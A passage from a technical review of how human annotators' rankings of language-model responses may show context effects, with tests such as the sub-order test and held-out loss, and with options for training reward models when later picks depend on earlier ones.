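Wu treats this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences as they answer, but the result may show less than that. Nobody swaps the responses in ordinary annotation, so the recorded choice is the one the person made with both responses on the screen. People can compare two texts carefully and still forget, a minute later, which one they preferred. Some of the justifications also matched the original choice, even though the participant had not reported a swap. It is more worrying that the participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the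 time, when random answers would give 50%.

The experiment used pairs, so it cannot show how people behave when they rank. Forgetting could weaken the influence of earlier picks, because annotators cannot react to a pick they don't remember, though a drag-and-drop ranking keeps earlier picks in view. But Wu also cites an experiment with faces in which swapped choices carried over into people's later choices. If the same happens with text, putting a response first could itself raise the annotator's opinion of it, and perhaps of similar responses.

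Errors in close comparisons do the most damage to a reward model. Wu trained reward models on pairs with some labels reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for reversing those with the largest differences. A context effect is also most likely to change the order of two nearly equal responses. It would not reverse every close pair, though, so it would do less harm than the reversals in this experiment.

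Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave different ratings to the same content in PRISM, a data set of rated conversations with chatbots. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In PluriHarms, a data set of prompts rated for harmfulness, the figure was 36% across seven pairs of similar prompts, but in four of those pairs one prompt really was more harmful than the other. For the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

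Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback does not reflect genuine preferences, but they accept that judgements are often stable when responses clearly differ in quality. Their data consist of single ratings, and some of the inconsistency may come from annotators using the scale differently on different occasions. An annotator who scores every response 20 points lower on a bad day would still rank them in the same order.

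They also distinguish between people who have no preference and people who construct one on the spot. Few people care which of two generic greetings is better, so their rankings would be mostly noise, and no context model could predict them. But one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. A bolder response on the same screen might push an annotator towards one reading. If so, context effects should be strongest on contested questions. Annotators probably also differ most on those questions, which would make it especially hard to separate context effects from differences between annotators.

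Tiredness or stress might change judgements as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support. This is a hypothesis, as they have no measurements from annotators who rank responses, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They propose several checks, including one for whether preferences drift during a session. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of judgements and in those cases makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain response, which would turn an even split between two responses into 53 to 47.

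If an annotator is under strain throughout a ranking, the strain affects every pick. It therefore acts like a temporary difference in taste, and would not mean that one pick affects the next. Tiredness that builds up during a single long ranking would look more like rank-dependent noise.

### Decoys and compromises

The best-known context effects in people are the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, and the compromise effect. The classic experiments used products described by a few numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the decoy effect usually did not appear when people tasted the products or saw their quality in a picture. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other options and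 do not already have a strong preference.

Responses don't come with numbers attached, so we might expect weaker effects among annotators. But annotators may well notice when one response is a worse copy of another, such as the same solution to a math problem with an added mistake. They can also see length at a glance, so a medium-length response might benefit from being compared with a very short one and a very long one. These are guesses by analogy rather than findings about annotators.

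### AI judges and people

The evidence about AI judges is more direct. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave two Llama 3 models sets of three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response was last in the list, the order reversed in 10.5% of cases with the smaller model and 7.1% with the larger one. When it was first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may have little to do with the content of the replacement, because any change to a prompt can reverse the order of two responses of similar quality. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often a trivial change would have the same effect.

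Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) dealt with this problem in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* by measuring the noise between repeated runs. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, on tasks such as identifying what a bank customer wants, where the options were short labels rather than responses. Adding even an irrelevant label changed the odds between the correct label and its closest rival by more than noise could explain.

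A label similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, which raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.10. This is a similarity effect, as with the red and blue buses, and the opposite of a decoy effect. Bakshi and colleagues found a shift of about the same size when they showed language-model judges near-copies of answers. The distortion in Jev's odds also grew with the number of labels, so longer lists of responses might cause more trouble for AI judges than short ones.

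Judging each option separately avoids most of this, but it can reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, extra labels barely changed its answers, but it identified the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Tripathi and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time when AI judges compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each response separately.

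No published experiment seems to directly test whether people's later picks among a language model's responses depend on their earlier ones. The closest human data are the ratings of answers shown together that Bakshi and colleagues analyzed. The raters did not pick answers one after another, so the data cannot show whether a first pick changes the second.

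## Testing whether later picks depend on earlier ones

A context-dependent model (CDM) fitted to annotators' rankings can predict them better than Plackett-Luce even if nobody's earlier picks affect their later ones, so better predictions alone don't show that later picks depend on earlier ones. In the earlier example of two equal camps, one preferring short responses and the other long ones, each annotator follows Plackett-Luce exactly. But after a short first pick, the other short response comes second 56% of the time, while a single Plackett-Luce model for the whole group predicts 33%.

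The CDM can match the 56% with one number. Each response lowers the score of the other response of the same length by 0.92 while both remain. At the first pick, this lowers all four scores equally, so each response gets a quarter of the picks. Once an annotator picks a short response, the other short one's score is no longer lowered, but the two long ones still lower each other's. The odds of picking the short response over each long one rise from 1:1 to 5:2. This looks like a strong context effect, although no annotator's tastes have changed.

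### Habit or taste

Economists have the same problem with repeat purchases. A shopper who keeps buying one brand may have preferred it from the start, or the first purchase may have made the next one more likely, an effect economists call state dependence. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes true dynamics, caused by state dependence, from spurious dynamics, caused by unmeasured differences between people.

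Researchers separate state dependence from lasting tastes by following the same shoppers over many purchases. The brand-choice model in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) gives each shopper their own lasting tastes, whereas earlier studies assumed a particular distribution of tastes across the population. Researchers can also check the order of purchases. If tastes are fixed and no purchase affects the next, a shopper is as likely to buy brands in the order A, A, B, B as A, B, A, B. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) derives a more general check of this kind. Data that fail the check do not establish state dependence, because tastes may have drifted or a passing influence may have lasted for several choices.

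Within a ranking, an annotator can pick each response only once, so there are no repeat purchases to compare. Fixed tastes can also explain any collection of rankings of the same responses. A population could contain one group of annotators for each possible order, with weights so far apart that the group's members almost always produce that order. With the right group sizes, this population matches any distribution of rankings as closely as we like. So however many people rank the same four responses, their rankings alone can't prove that one pick affected the next.

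Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) describe the general problem in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. In their example, dog people choose a dog 75% of the time and cat people choose one 25% of the time, whether or not a fish is available. But dog people mostly see sets with a fish, and cat people mostly see sets without one. In the pooled data, people choose a dog 50% of the time when there is no fish and 70% of the time when there is one, so the fish seems to make dogs more attractive.

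Rankings create this kind of confounding automatically, because everyone makes the first pick from the same set, but each person's tastes determine what is left for the second. Tomlinson and colleagues also derive the CDM without any context effects, by using the available set as a stand-in for missing facts about the person. In a ranking, the responses still available would stand in for a fact such as "this person has already picked a short response."

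This problem has misled researchers. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) reports strong context effects in a survey about cars. For example, having more trucks in a set seemed to make trucks more attractive. The effects were so large that the researchers looked up how the survey worked and found that its designers had built each person's options around that person's stated preferences.

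### Held-out loss by position

Some tests need only ordinary rankings. The simplest is to fit competing models to part of the data and measure how well they predict each pick in the rest:

loss at pick k = average of −ln P(response picked at k, given the remaining set)

Seshadri and colleagues used this measure and found that the CDM's gains on Irish ballots were just below first place. The expected losses for the two camps of annotators are as follows.

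| Pick | Plackett-Luce | CDM | Mixture of two Plackett-Luce types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 1.099 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.690 |

The test correctly shows that first picks help predict second picks, but it gives almost no evidence about why, because the CDM and the mixture predict the second pick equally well. They differ only at the third pick, when one short and one long response remain. The remaining short response wins 56% of the time if the annotator picked a short response and then a long one, but 44% of the time if the long one came first, because the first pick is better evidence of taste than the second. The CDM doesn't use the order of earlier picks, so it predicts 50% in both cases.

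This difference adds only 0.003 per ranking to the evidence for the mixture. It would take about 930 rankings of the same four responses before the evidence favored the mixture by 20 to 1 on average. Even then, a context effect in which the first pick matters more than the second could produce the same pattern.

### Refitting on each rank

The pooling test, which checks whether each pick needs its own scores, does not detect the dependence in the two-camps example. The first pick predicts the second, but the four responses are equally popular at every pick, so their scores stay equal.

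In other populations, the scores can change even when each annotator's tastes stay the same, either because tastes differ between annotators or because, as Yan and Yoo showed, the noise does not follow a Gumbel distribution. Refitting is still a useful check on whether one set of scores can describe the whole ranking, but it is a poor test of whether one pick affects another.

### Adjusting for each annotator's tastes

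If differences in taste are the likely explanation, a developer can try to measure them. Each annotator's rankings of other prompts show how much that person likes long responses, for example. The developer adds this to the model:

score of response x for annotator i = r(x) + b(i) × length of x

Here b(i) is annotator i's taste for length. If earlier picks still improve the predictions after this adjustment, a context effect becomes more plausible.

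The estimates of taste have to be good. In the example, an annotator's first pick on one other prompt of the same kind identifies their camp 80% of the time, and the majority of five such picks identifies it 94% of the time. Suppose the developer has only one such pick per annotator. Among annotators who picked a short response on that other prompt, 80% prefer brevity. If they also pick a short response first on the prompt being tested, a model that keeps that probability at 80% predicts that the other short response will come second 56% of the time. The true figure is 63%, because the new pick is further evidence that they prefer brevity. The gap of almost eight points looks like a context effect. To avoid this, the model should treat b(i) as uncertain and update it after each pick.

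Tomlinson and colleagues show how much such an adjustment can matter. They reanalyzed two surveys that researchers often use to demonstrate context effects, both about how San Francisco residents travel. The options in these surveys depended on the traveler. For example, walking was an option only for people who lived less than four miles from their destination. For trips to work, adding context terms to a simple model improved the log-likelihood by 85, far more than chance would explain. Once the model included facts about each traveler, the context terms added only 20, which was no longer significant (p = 0.08). For shopping trips, the gain fell from 96 to 29 (p = 0.36).

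For hotel bookings on Expedia, the same adjustment reduced the gain from context only slightly, from 2,345 to 2,294. But the available customer data, such as the number of children in the party, is a weak indicator of taste in hotels. An effect that remains after the adjustment may therefore be a real context effect, or it may reflect tastes that the data did not capture.

Other prompts can reveal an annotator's tastes only if the responses to them differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found large differences in the values they preferred in responses. But when the researchers drew sets of four responses from a single language model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, so an annotator's taste for such responses would rarely show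 up in those data. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

The same team's public data set, Community Alignment, contains many conversations per annotator and more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged. It is therefore well suited to estimating how annotators differ, although they chose a preferred response rather than ranking all the responses.

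### The sub-order test

A developer can remove the doubt about unmeasured tastes with an experiment that randomly assigns annotators to two groups. One group ranks responses a, b and c, and the other ranks the same three plus a fourth, d. The developer then crosses d out of the second group's rankings and compares the orders of a, b and c in the two groups. This sub-order test checks directly for context-independent preference as Li and colleagues define it.

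Any population with fixed utilities passes the test. Suppose each annotator forms a noisy impression of each response and sorts the responses by those impressions. Adding d doesn't change the order of the other responses, so crossing it out leaves the ranking the annotator would have given without it. This is true whatever the annotator's tastes or the shape of the noise, so it is also true of any mixture of annotators. Random assignment makes the mixture the same in both groups, apart from chance. Annotators who instead pick one response at a time, with fresh noise for each pick, also pass if each follows Plackett-Luce.

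The two camps show why this test is more informative than comparing models. If annotators see both short responses but only one long one, the long response comes first 39% of the time, which matches how often it finishes above both short ones in the full rankings of four. The CDM that perfectly fitted the second picks predicts 56% for the smaller set, because it treats the absence of the other long response as a boost to the one shown.

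The test needs complete rankings, because first picks alone can differ between the test's groups even when each person's odds of choosing one item over another stay fixed. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal groups of people. The odds of choosing a over b are always 2 to 3 in the first group and 9 to 1 in the second. People in the second group nearly always choose c when it is available, so most choices of a or b come from the first group, and b is chosen more often than a (30.5% to 24.5%). When d replaces c, it attracts half the first group instead, and a is chosen more often than b (55% to 20%). In complete rankings, a would finish above b 65% of the time whether the third option was c or d.

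First picks alone are enough in one case. In a random utility model, adding a new response d can never raise another response's share of first picks. If people are randomly assigned to see d and another response's share still rises, no mixture of fixed tastes can explain the result.

### What a failed sub-order test means

Annotators can fail the test because they become less careful further down the ranking. In the earlier example, where the noise doubles at the second pick, B beats C 73% of the time when annotators compare only those two. When A is included, most annotators pick it first and then compare B and C at the noisier second pick, so B finishes above C only 66% of the time.

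If annotators have the same tastes, extra noise of this kind moves the odds closer to even but can't reverse them. A reversal therefore suggests that context affects the choice, as in the CDM example, where adding c cuts the share of people who rank a above b from 55% to 39%.

A mixed population can produce a reversal without any context effect, though only in special circumstances. Suppose that 55% of annotators rank response a above b nine times out of ten, and the other 45% rank b above a equally often. Overall, a ranks above b 54% of the time. Suppose we then add a response d that the first group always ranks first and the second group always ranks last. If the noise doubles after the first pick, the first group ranks a above b only 75% of the time, while the second group is as reliable as before. Overall, a now ranks above b only 46% of the time. Checking whether the reversal also appears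 among annotators with similar tastes would help to rule out this explanation.

The way annotators build the ranking can also matter. In the earlier example, where the annotator inserts responses one at a time, a beats c 89% of the time when they are the only two and 94% of the time when b is present, so here adding b moves the odds further from even. Shuffling the responses on the screen would at least stop the same one from always benefiting.

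Passing the test doesn't rule out context effects either, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. A fuller answer might make a similar short one look incomplete on one prompt and pleasantly concise on another. It is better to choose d for a reason and predict the direction of its effect in advance. For example, d could be a fuller version of a, with the prediction that it makes a lose to b more often.

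### Separating earlier picks from the responses shown

Even a clear failure of the sub-order test doesn't show whether annotators reacted to seeing d or to ranking it. Rankings of one set often can't distinguish these two explanations, as the equivalence between forward and backward models shows. To isolate the effect of earlier picks, the developer has to keep the set fixed and change how annotators go through it.

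One option is to vary the order of the questions. All annotators see the same four responses. Half pick the best response, then the next best, and so on, while the other half first say which of b and c is better and then rank the rest. If earlier picks don't matter, b should beat c equally often in both groups. The comparison has to include all annotators, because those who picked a first have particular tastes, and looking only at them would bring back the original selection problem.

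Another option is to vary whether a response stays visible after the annotator picks it. For the same a, b, c example, the table shows how often annotators would rank a above b under two explanations.

| Situation | c has its effect while it is on the screen | c has its effect once the annotator has picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator never sees c | 55% | 35% |
| Annotator sees c but compares a and b first | 35% | 35% |
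| Annotator picks c, which then disappears | 55% | 55% |
| Annotator picks c, which stays visible | 35% | 55% |

The last two rows are the most useful because the software can decide at random whether to hide c after the annotator has picked it, so both groups contain the same mix of people who like c. Any difference between the groups must come from whether c is still on the screen. If the groups agree with each other but differ from annotators who compare a and b first, picking c may itself affect the later choice, though differences in taste could also explain this.

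A variation on the choice-blindness experiment could randomize which response annotators believe they picked, so that it doesn't depend on their taste. After an annotator picks a response, the software would sometimes present a different one as the annotator's choice and then ask for the next pick. Because this would deceive annotators, the developer would have to explain the swap afterwards and keep the results out of the training data. Wu argues that the usual training process assumes that judgements do not depend on how they are collected. Experiments like these would test that assumption for rankings.

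### How many rankings the tests need

Suppose that the developer has chosen one pair of responses in advance and wants to know whether its order changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

rankings, where p and q are the shares of annotators who put a above b in the two groups.

| Change in the share who put a above b | Rankings per group |
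|---|---|
| 55% to 39%, as in the CDM example | 150 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
| 50% to 52.5%, the shift that near-copies caused among AI judges | 6,300 |

These figures assume independent rankings. If each annotator contributes 20 rankings and the correlation between rankings by the same annotator is 0.05, the developer needs almost twice as many rankings. Randomly assigning each annotator three responses to rank on some prompts and four on others would remove much of this problem, because each annotator's tastes would then affect both groups.

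Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in general is much harder than testing a single pair, because IIA can fail in a great many ways and a general test has to look for all of them. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that the number of choices needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the square root of the total size of all the sets tested. If the test covers every possible set of two or more items, that total is 28 for four items and about 10.5 million for 20, so the minimum number of choices rises about 600-fold.

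Standard tests of IIA are a poor shortcut. The best-known ones, by Hausman and McFadden and by Small and Hsiao, check whether the estimated scores change when one of the options is removed. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations by Cheng and Long in which such tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples.

### Combining many small tests

Few developers can afford to have thousands of people rank the same responses, but they can combine evidence from many prompts. If they predicted the direction of the effect, they can pool the results for the chosen pairs. Otherwise, they can measure how far the choices on each prompt depart from IIA and add up the departures.

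Corrêa and colleagues did this for judgements of similarity. Paid participants saw a picture of a food and chose the most similar food from three or four others. In one survey, the researchers designed pairs of questions to reveal context effects. In the other, they drew 100 sets of four foods at random and asked about each set and every set of three within it. Each of these questions received about 30 answers.

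A classical test added up the differences between the observed choices and the best predictions under IIA. A Bayesian test fitted an IIA model to all the questions, generated artificial data from it, and checked how often those data departed from the model as much as the real data did. Both tests rejected IIA in both surveys. For the random sets, the p-values were 0.00002 and 0.0056.

The researchers measured the size of the effect by letting each food's score shift at random from one set to another. In the random survey, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 1.6 for the scores. A typical shift would turn an even choice between two foods into roughly 57 to 43. The ratio of shifts to scores was about the same in the survey they had designed to produce context effects, so the effects were not limited to specially chosen questions.

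They also tried a model in which each set could only scale all the scores by the same factor, much as rank-dependent noise does. It fitted the random survey less well than the model with separate shifts (p = 0.066 against 0.518), but not badly enough to be rejected.

Corrêa and colleagues tested for a mixed population because one could violate IIA. They calculated how surprising each participant's answers were, given everyone's answers, and checked whether the range from the least to the most surprising was too wide. The range was too wide at first (p = 0.0315), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27). They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and that context effects were the likely cause of the IIA violations.

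This check can find a few unusual people, but it can miss large groups with opposite tastes. In the two-camp example, every response gets a quarter of the first picks overall, so everyone's picks are equally surprising, the range is zero, and the two equal camps pass the check. As the researchers argue, people may well agree more about which foods look alike than about which answer is best. For preferences between responses, a developer would need a stronger check, such as whether an annotator's picks on one prompt predict their picks on others.

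### What to record

Existing data sets rarely contain everything these tests require. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a public data set from OpenAI, comes close. Roughly 1,000 people each ranked four responses per prompt, for up to 20 prompts. The data include a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator, so researchers can estimate someone's tastes from their other rankings. But they record only the final order, not the sequence or timing of the clicks.

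CoVal also lacks suitable overlapping sets. In a follow-up study, 685 of the participants returned to prompts they had seen before and ranked three responses to each: the crowd's original favorite and two new versions of it. Only one response per prompt therefore appeared in both studies, and a sub-order test needs at least two. Reusing three of the original four responses, with random assignment, would have made the test possible with little extra work.

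A developer who is collecting new rankings can plan for the tests from the start.

| What to record or include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous identifier for each annotator | Estimating tastes from other prompts |
| The sequence and time of every placement, including changes | Knowing which picks really came earlier |
| The order on the screen, and which responses stayed visible | Separating the effects of position, visibility and earlier picks |
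| Ties and "no preference" answers | Telling indifference from disagreement |
| Some sets that the same person ranks twice | Separating lasting tastes from momentary noise |
| Overlapping sets, assigned at random | The sub-order test |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines two of these additions for pairwise data: repeated judgements by the same annotator and the option to abstain. Anonymous forced choices do not distinguish between lasting differences between people, momentary noise and a lack of preference. The additional data help to separate them.

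Response times may help when annotators must remain anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average preference of a group whose members differ, which choices alone cannot do. But annotators probably differ in how cautious they are, and the result is for single choices between two options. In a ranking, an annotator may have already decided on the second pick while reading the options to make the first, so a fast second pick would not necessarily mean a strong preference.

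## Training a reward model when the picks are dependent

Even if the tests show that earlier picks change later ones, a developer can't fit the context-dependent model (CDM) item by item, because most responses appear in only one ranking. A reward model also has to score new responses all the time, and a model fitted item by item has no scores for them. Even the San Francisco school model had no scores for programs that were new in the test year, so Awadelkarim and colleagues excluded those programs, which removed 804 households from the test data.

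The context effects therefore have to come from shared features, such as length or tone.

### Context effects between features

In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson let the average features of a set change how much each feature counts. Their linear context logit is

score of x in S = [θ + A m(S)] · f(x)

Here f(x) lists the d features of item x, m(S) is the average of these lists over the set S, θ holds the base weight of each feature, and A is a d-by-d table of context effects. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The model has d² + d parameters, so with ten features it has 110, however many responses there are.

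Suppose that length, in hundreds of words, is the only feature, with θ = 1 and A = −0.4, and that a set contains responses of 100, 300 and 500 words. The average length is 300 words, so the weight on length is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, and the shortest response is favoured over the middle one by odds of about 3 to 2. If an annotator picks the longest response first, the average of the other two is 200 words and the weight rises to 0.2. The middle response is then favoured over the shortest by the same odds.

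In a reward model, a neural network can supply the base score r(x), with context terms for only a few features. For responses ranked 1 to K, the loss is

L = −Σ ln{exp[s(k, Sₖ)] / (exp[s(k, Sₖ)] + … + exp[s(K, Sₖ)])} + λ × (sum of the squared entries of A)

The first sum runs over picks k = 1 to K − 1. Sₖ is the remaining set at pick k, and s(x, S) = r(x) + [A m(S)] · f(x). When A = 0, the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss. The penalty λ pulls the model towards Plackett-Luce unless the rankings are good evidence for departing from it.

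With fixed features and no neural network, the loss is convex, so gradient descent can find the best fit. If length is the only feature, two sets of responses are enough to determine the model, provided that their average lengths differ and each set contains responses of different lengths.

Tomlinson and Benson tested the model on 5,000 people's favorites, each chosen from ten types of sushi drawn at random from 100. The context terms improved the fit (p = 0.00000016), and people who saw oilier selections seemed to dislike oiliness more. But on held-out data, the context terms did not help the model rank people's actual favorites nearer the top. A mixture model with fixed tastes and no context effects also gave more than half of the improvement in fit. The context terms may therefore reflect differences between people as much as the effect of the selection.

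*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) assumes that people compare two items only on the features that differ most between them. In one survey about the shapes of electoral districts, everyone judged district A more compact than B, and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C. No fixed set of scores for the three districts can produce this pattern. Bower and Balzano suggest that B and C look so alike that people have to consider every feature, whereas they decide the other comparisons on one obvious difference.

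Their model learns a weight for every feature, and its final ranking uses all of them. Suppose response A is more accurate than B, which is worth 1 point, and B is longer, which is worth 0.75. If annotators notice only length, they choose A 32% of the time. The model would still score A 0.25 points higher. This correction is useful if annotators would have valued accuracy had they noticed it. But the developer has to specify in advance which features people notice, and a wrong guess could lead the model to override a real preference.

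### Networks that read the whole set

A neural network can learn the context effects without a formula for them. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, propose two designs. "First evaluate then aggregate" (FETA) scores each item against every other item and averages the results:

score of x = U₀(x) + average of U₁(x, y) over the other items y

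U₀ and U₁ are both neural networks. In one of the paper's examples, U₀ is zero, so an item's score is the average of its U₁ values against the other items in the set. U₁ gives item a 0.7 against b, 0.5 against c and 0.1 against d, and gives item b 0.2 against a, 0.8 against c and 0.9 against d. In the set {a, b, c}, a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.5. If d replaces c, b scores higher than a, by 0.55 to 0.4.

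"First aggregate then evaluate" (FATE) averages the whole set into one summary, then scores each item against that summary. This takes less computation for long lists, because the number of steps grows with the number of items instead of the number of pairs. *DeepHalo*, described earlier, also uses such a summary.

Both designs score the full set once and sort by score, so a response's score depends on the other responses in the set but not on which of them were picked earlier. To model dependence between picks, the developer has to rescore the remaining responses after each pick.

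Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model that reads, in one pass, all the responses to a question about an image or video. They compared it with a model that reads each response separately, using the same training data. With one base model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.0% to 64.8%. With another, it rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and reading responses separately was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks of paired responses. The training loss also differed between the two methods, so joint reading may not account for the whole gain.

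In a language model that reads from left to right, the first response's score cannot depend on the later responses. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training so that the model would not favor any particular position.

A model that can see the other options may still use them poorly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, tested models that choose actions for AI agents. On one set of choices, the best model that scored options separately was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the best that read them together. When the task was to decide whether the available functions could handle a request, reading the options together did better, by 75.9% to 60.9%. Models that read options together learned to use the relationships between them when their training included tasks that required it, such as finding the tool with the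 median fee.

### Which score to use as the reward

A context model gives a response a different score in each set, but a reward model should give it a single score. The rankings do not determine the base score, which is the score without the context terms, even though it is the obvious one to use.

In the earlier a, b, c example, the forward model has base scores of 1.0 for a and 0.8 for b, but the equivalent backward model has 0.4 for a and 1.0 for b, so a is the better response by the forward scores and b is better by the backward scores.

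The forward base score is supposed to be the value of a response standing alone. We can't observe this value in choice data, because every choice involves at least two responses. We could raise b's base score from 0.8 to 1.3 and let b's presence add 0.5 to each rival's score. Every score in any set containing b would rise by 0.5, so no probability would change, but b's base score would be higher than a's. Awadelkarim and colleagues use a penalty on large parameters to select one of the many equivalent solutions. That is fine for predicting choices, but the order of the base scores can depend on the penalty instead of the annotators' choices.

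The backward base score is easier to interpret. It is the score at the first pick, so it measures a response's value among the other responses shown. In the example, b leads a on this measure only because c is present. If c came from a model that nobody uses any more, the reward would still reflect c's influence.

Feature-based models have a similar problem, because the base score depends on where we set each feature's zero. In the length example, the base weight is 1 if we measure length from zero words, so longer responses get higher rewards. If we measure length from 300 words, the same model has a base weight of −0.2, and shorter responses get higher rewards. Tomlinson and Benson set the zero at the average of the data, so their base score describes a response in a set with average features.

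A third option is the average win rate against a reference set, R:

V(x) = average of P(x beats z) over the responses z in R

This uses only choice probabilities, so moving points between base scores and context terms does not affect it. Under the forward model, a beats b 55% of the time and c 60%, while b beats a 45% of the time and c 73%. Averaged over the other two responses, b wins 59% of the time and a wins 57%. The result depends on the reference set, and a would have the higher average if fewer than about 27% of the reference responses were like c.

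The developer should collect at least some of these comparisons directly, because the forward and backward models make different predictions for them and full rankings cannot show which model is right.

Most chatbots show users one answer, without the alternatives the annotator saw, so the reward should exclude the effect of those alternatives on the annotator's choice. Ideally, the reward would be the value of a response on its own, if choices could measure that. Asking annotators to rate some responses shown alone would provide a rough check, although people use rating scales differently.

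The best practical choice seems to be the average win rate against a reference set of answers that users might otherwise receive, such as the current model's. However, this measure compresses differences between the strongest responses. Responses that win 95% and 99% of comparisons get similar scores, although their log-odds differ by 1.65. If the product shows several suggestions at once, as in the customer-service example, the context effects are part of what users experience, so there is a case for keeping them.

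### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause | Change to the training | Reward to use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later picks are noisier | A scale for each rank | The ordinary score | Harmful if the diagnosis is wrong |
| Annotators have different tastes | Annotator effects or a mixture | A combination of the annotators' rewards | Several rankings from each annotator |
| Other responses change the judgement | Context terms | Win rate, or the score in a fixed context | Overlapping sets and more parameters |
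| Unknown | Fewer ranks, or separate pairs | The ordinary score | Less information for the same reading |

The easiest correction is to fit a separate scale for each rank. A scale of 0.5 at the second pick halves the effect of each error there on the scores, so noisy picks change them less. But in the earlier 70/30 example, where one brief response competes with three detailed ones, this correction does worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce, whether or not the developer allows negative scales. The brief response wins 30% of first picks and none of the later ones. The best fit gives it a weight of 1.29, compared with 1 for each detailed response, and makes the later scales negative. The reward model then scores the brief response highest, as it would if trained on top picks alone. If the developer doesn't allow negative scales, the order is right, but the gap between the brief and detailed responses'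 scores almost disappears.

When annotators have different tastes, the developer can give each one a separate reward function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small number of shared reward functions and represents each annotator's reward function as a weighted combination of them. Once the shared functions are fixed, the method can estimate a new annotator's weights from very few comparisons.

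The developer then has to combine the annotators' rewards, and the rule they use can change the result. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer a detailed response by 1 point and 30% prefer a brief one by 3. The average reward favors the brief response by 0.2, but the detailed one wins 53% of comparisons. A large reward gap can mean that someone chooses very consistently rather than that they care more, so averaging may give extra influence to the most consistent annotators.

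When context effects are real, the developer can fit context terms during training, then either leave them out of the reward or calculate them using a fixed reference set. Otherwise, a response could get a higher reward just because it was sampled alongside weak ones.

If the cause of the dependence is unknown, using fewer ranks limits the damage from unreliable lower picks, but keeping only the first pick is dangerous. The next table shows what a reward model learns from the Plackett-Luce loss in the 70/30 example.

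| Picks used | Fitted weight of the brief response | Predicted share who prefer a detailed response |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.29 | 44% |
| First two | 0.54 | 65% |
| All three | 0.26 | 80% |
| Correct value | 0.43 | 70% |

Adding the second pick restores the right order and comes closest to the correct gap. Two picks won't always be best, but the example shows that one extra pick can add a lot of information.

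Showing annotators each pair separately avoids any influence from a third response. That influence remains in pairs taken from a longer ranking, because the annotator saw the other responses while ordering them. But collecting all six pairs of four responses separately means reading 12 responses instead of four. Pairs also make the problem harder to diagnose later because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes, they cannot be used to identify hidden types of annotator.

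Pairwise comparisons also have context effects. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts, so a predicted 70% became 76%. People may judge near-copies on the few details that differ, although differences between voters could also explain the result. Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect by giving each kind of pair its own scale. Reward-model data often mix pairs from one language model with pairs from different ones, and they hypothesize that a similar correction might help there.

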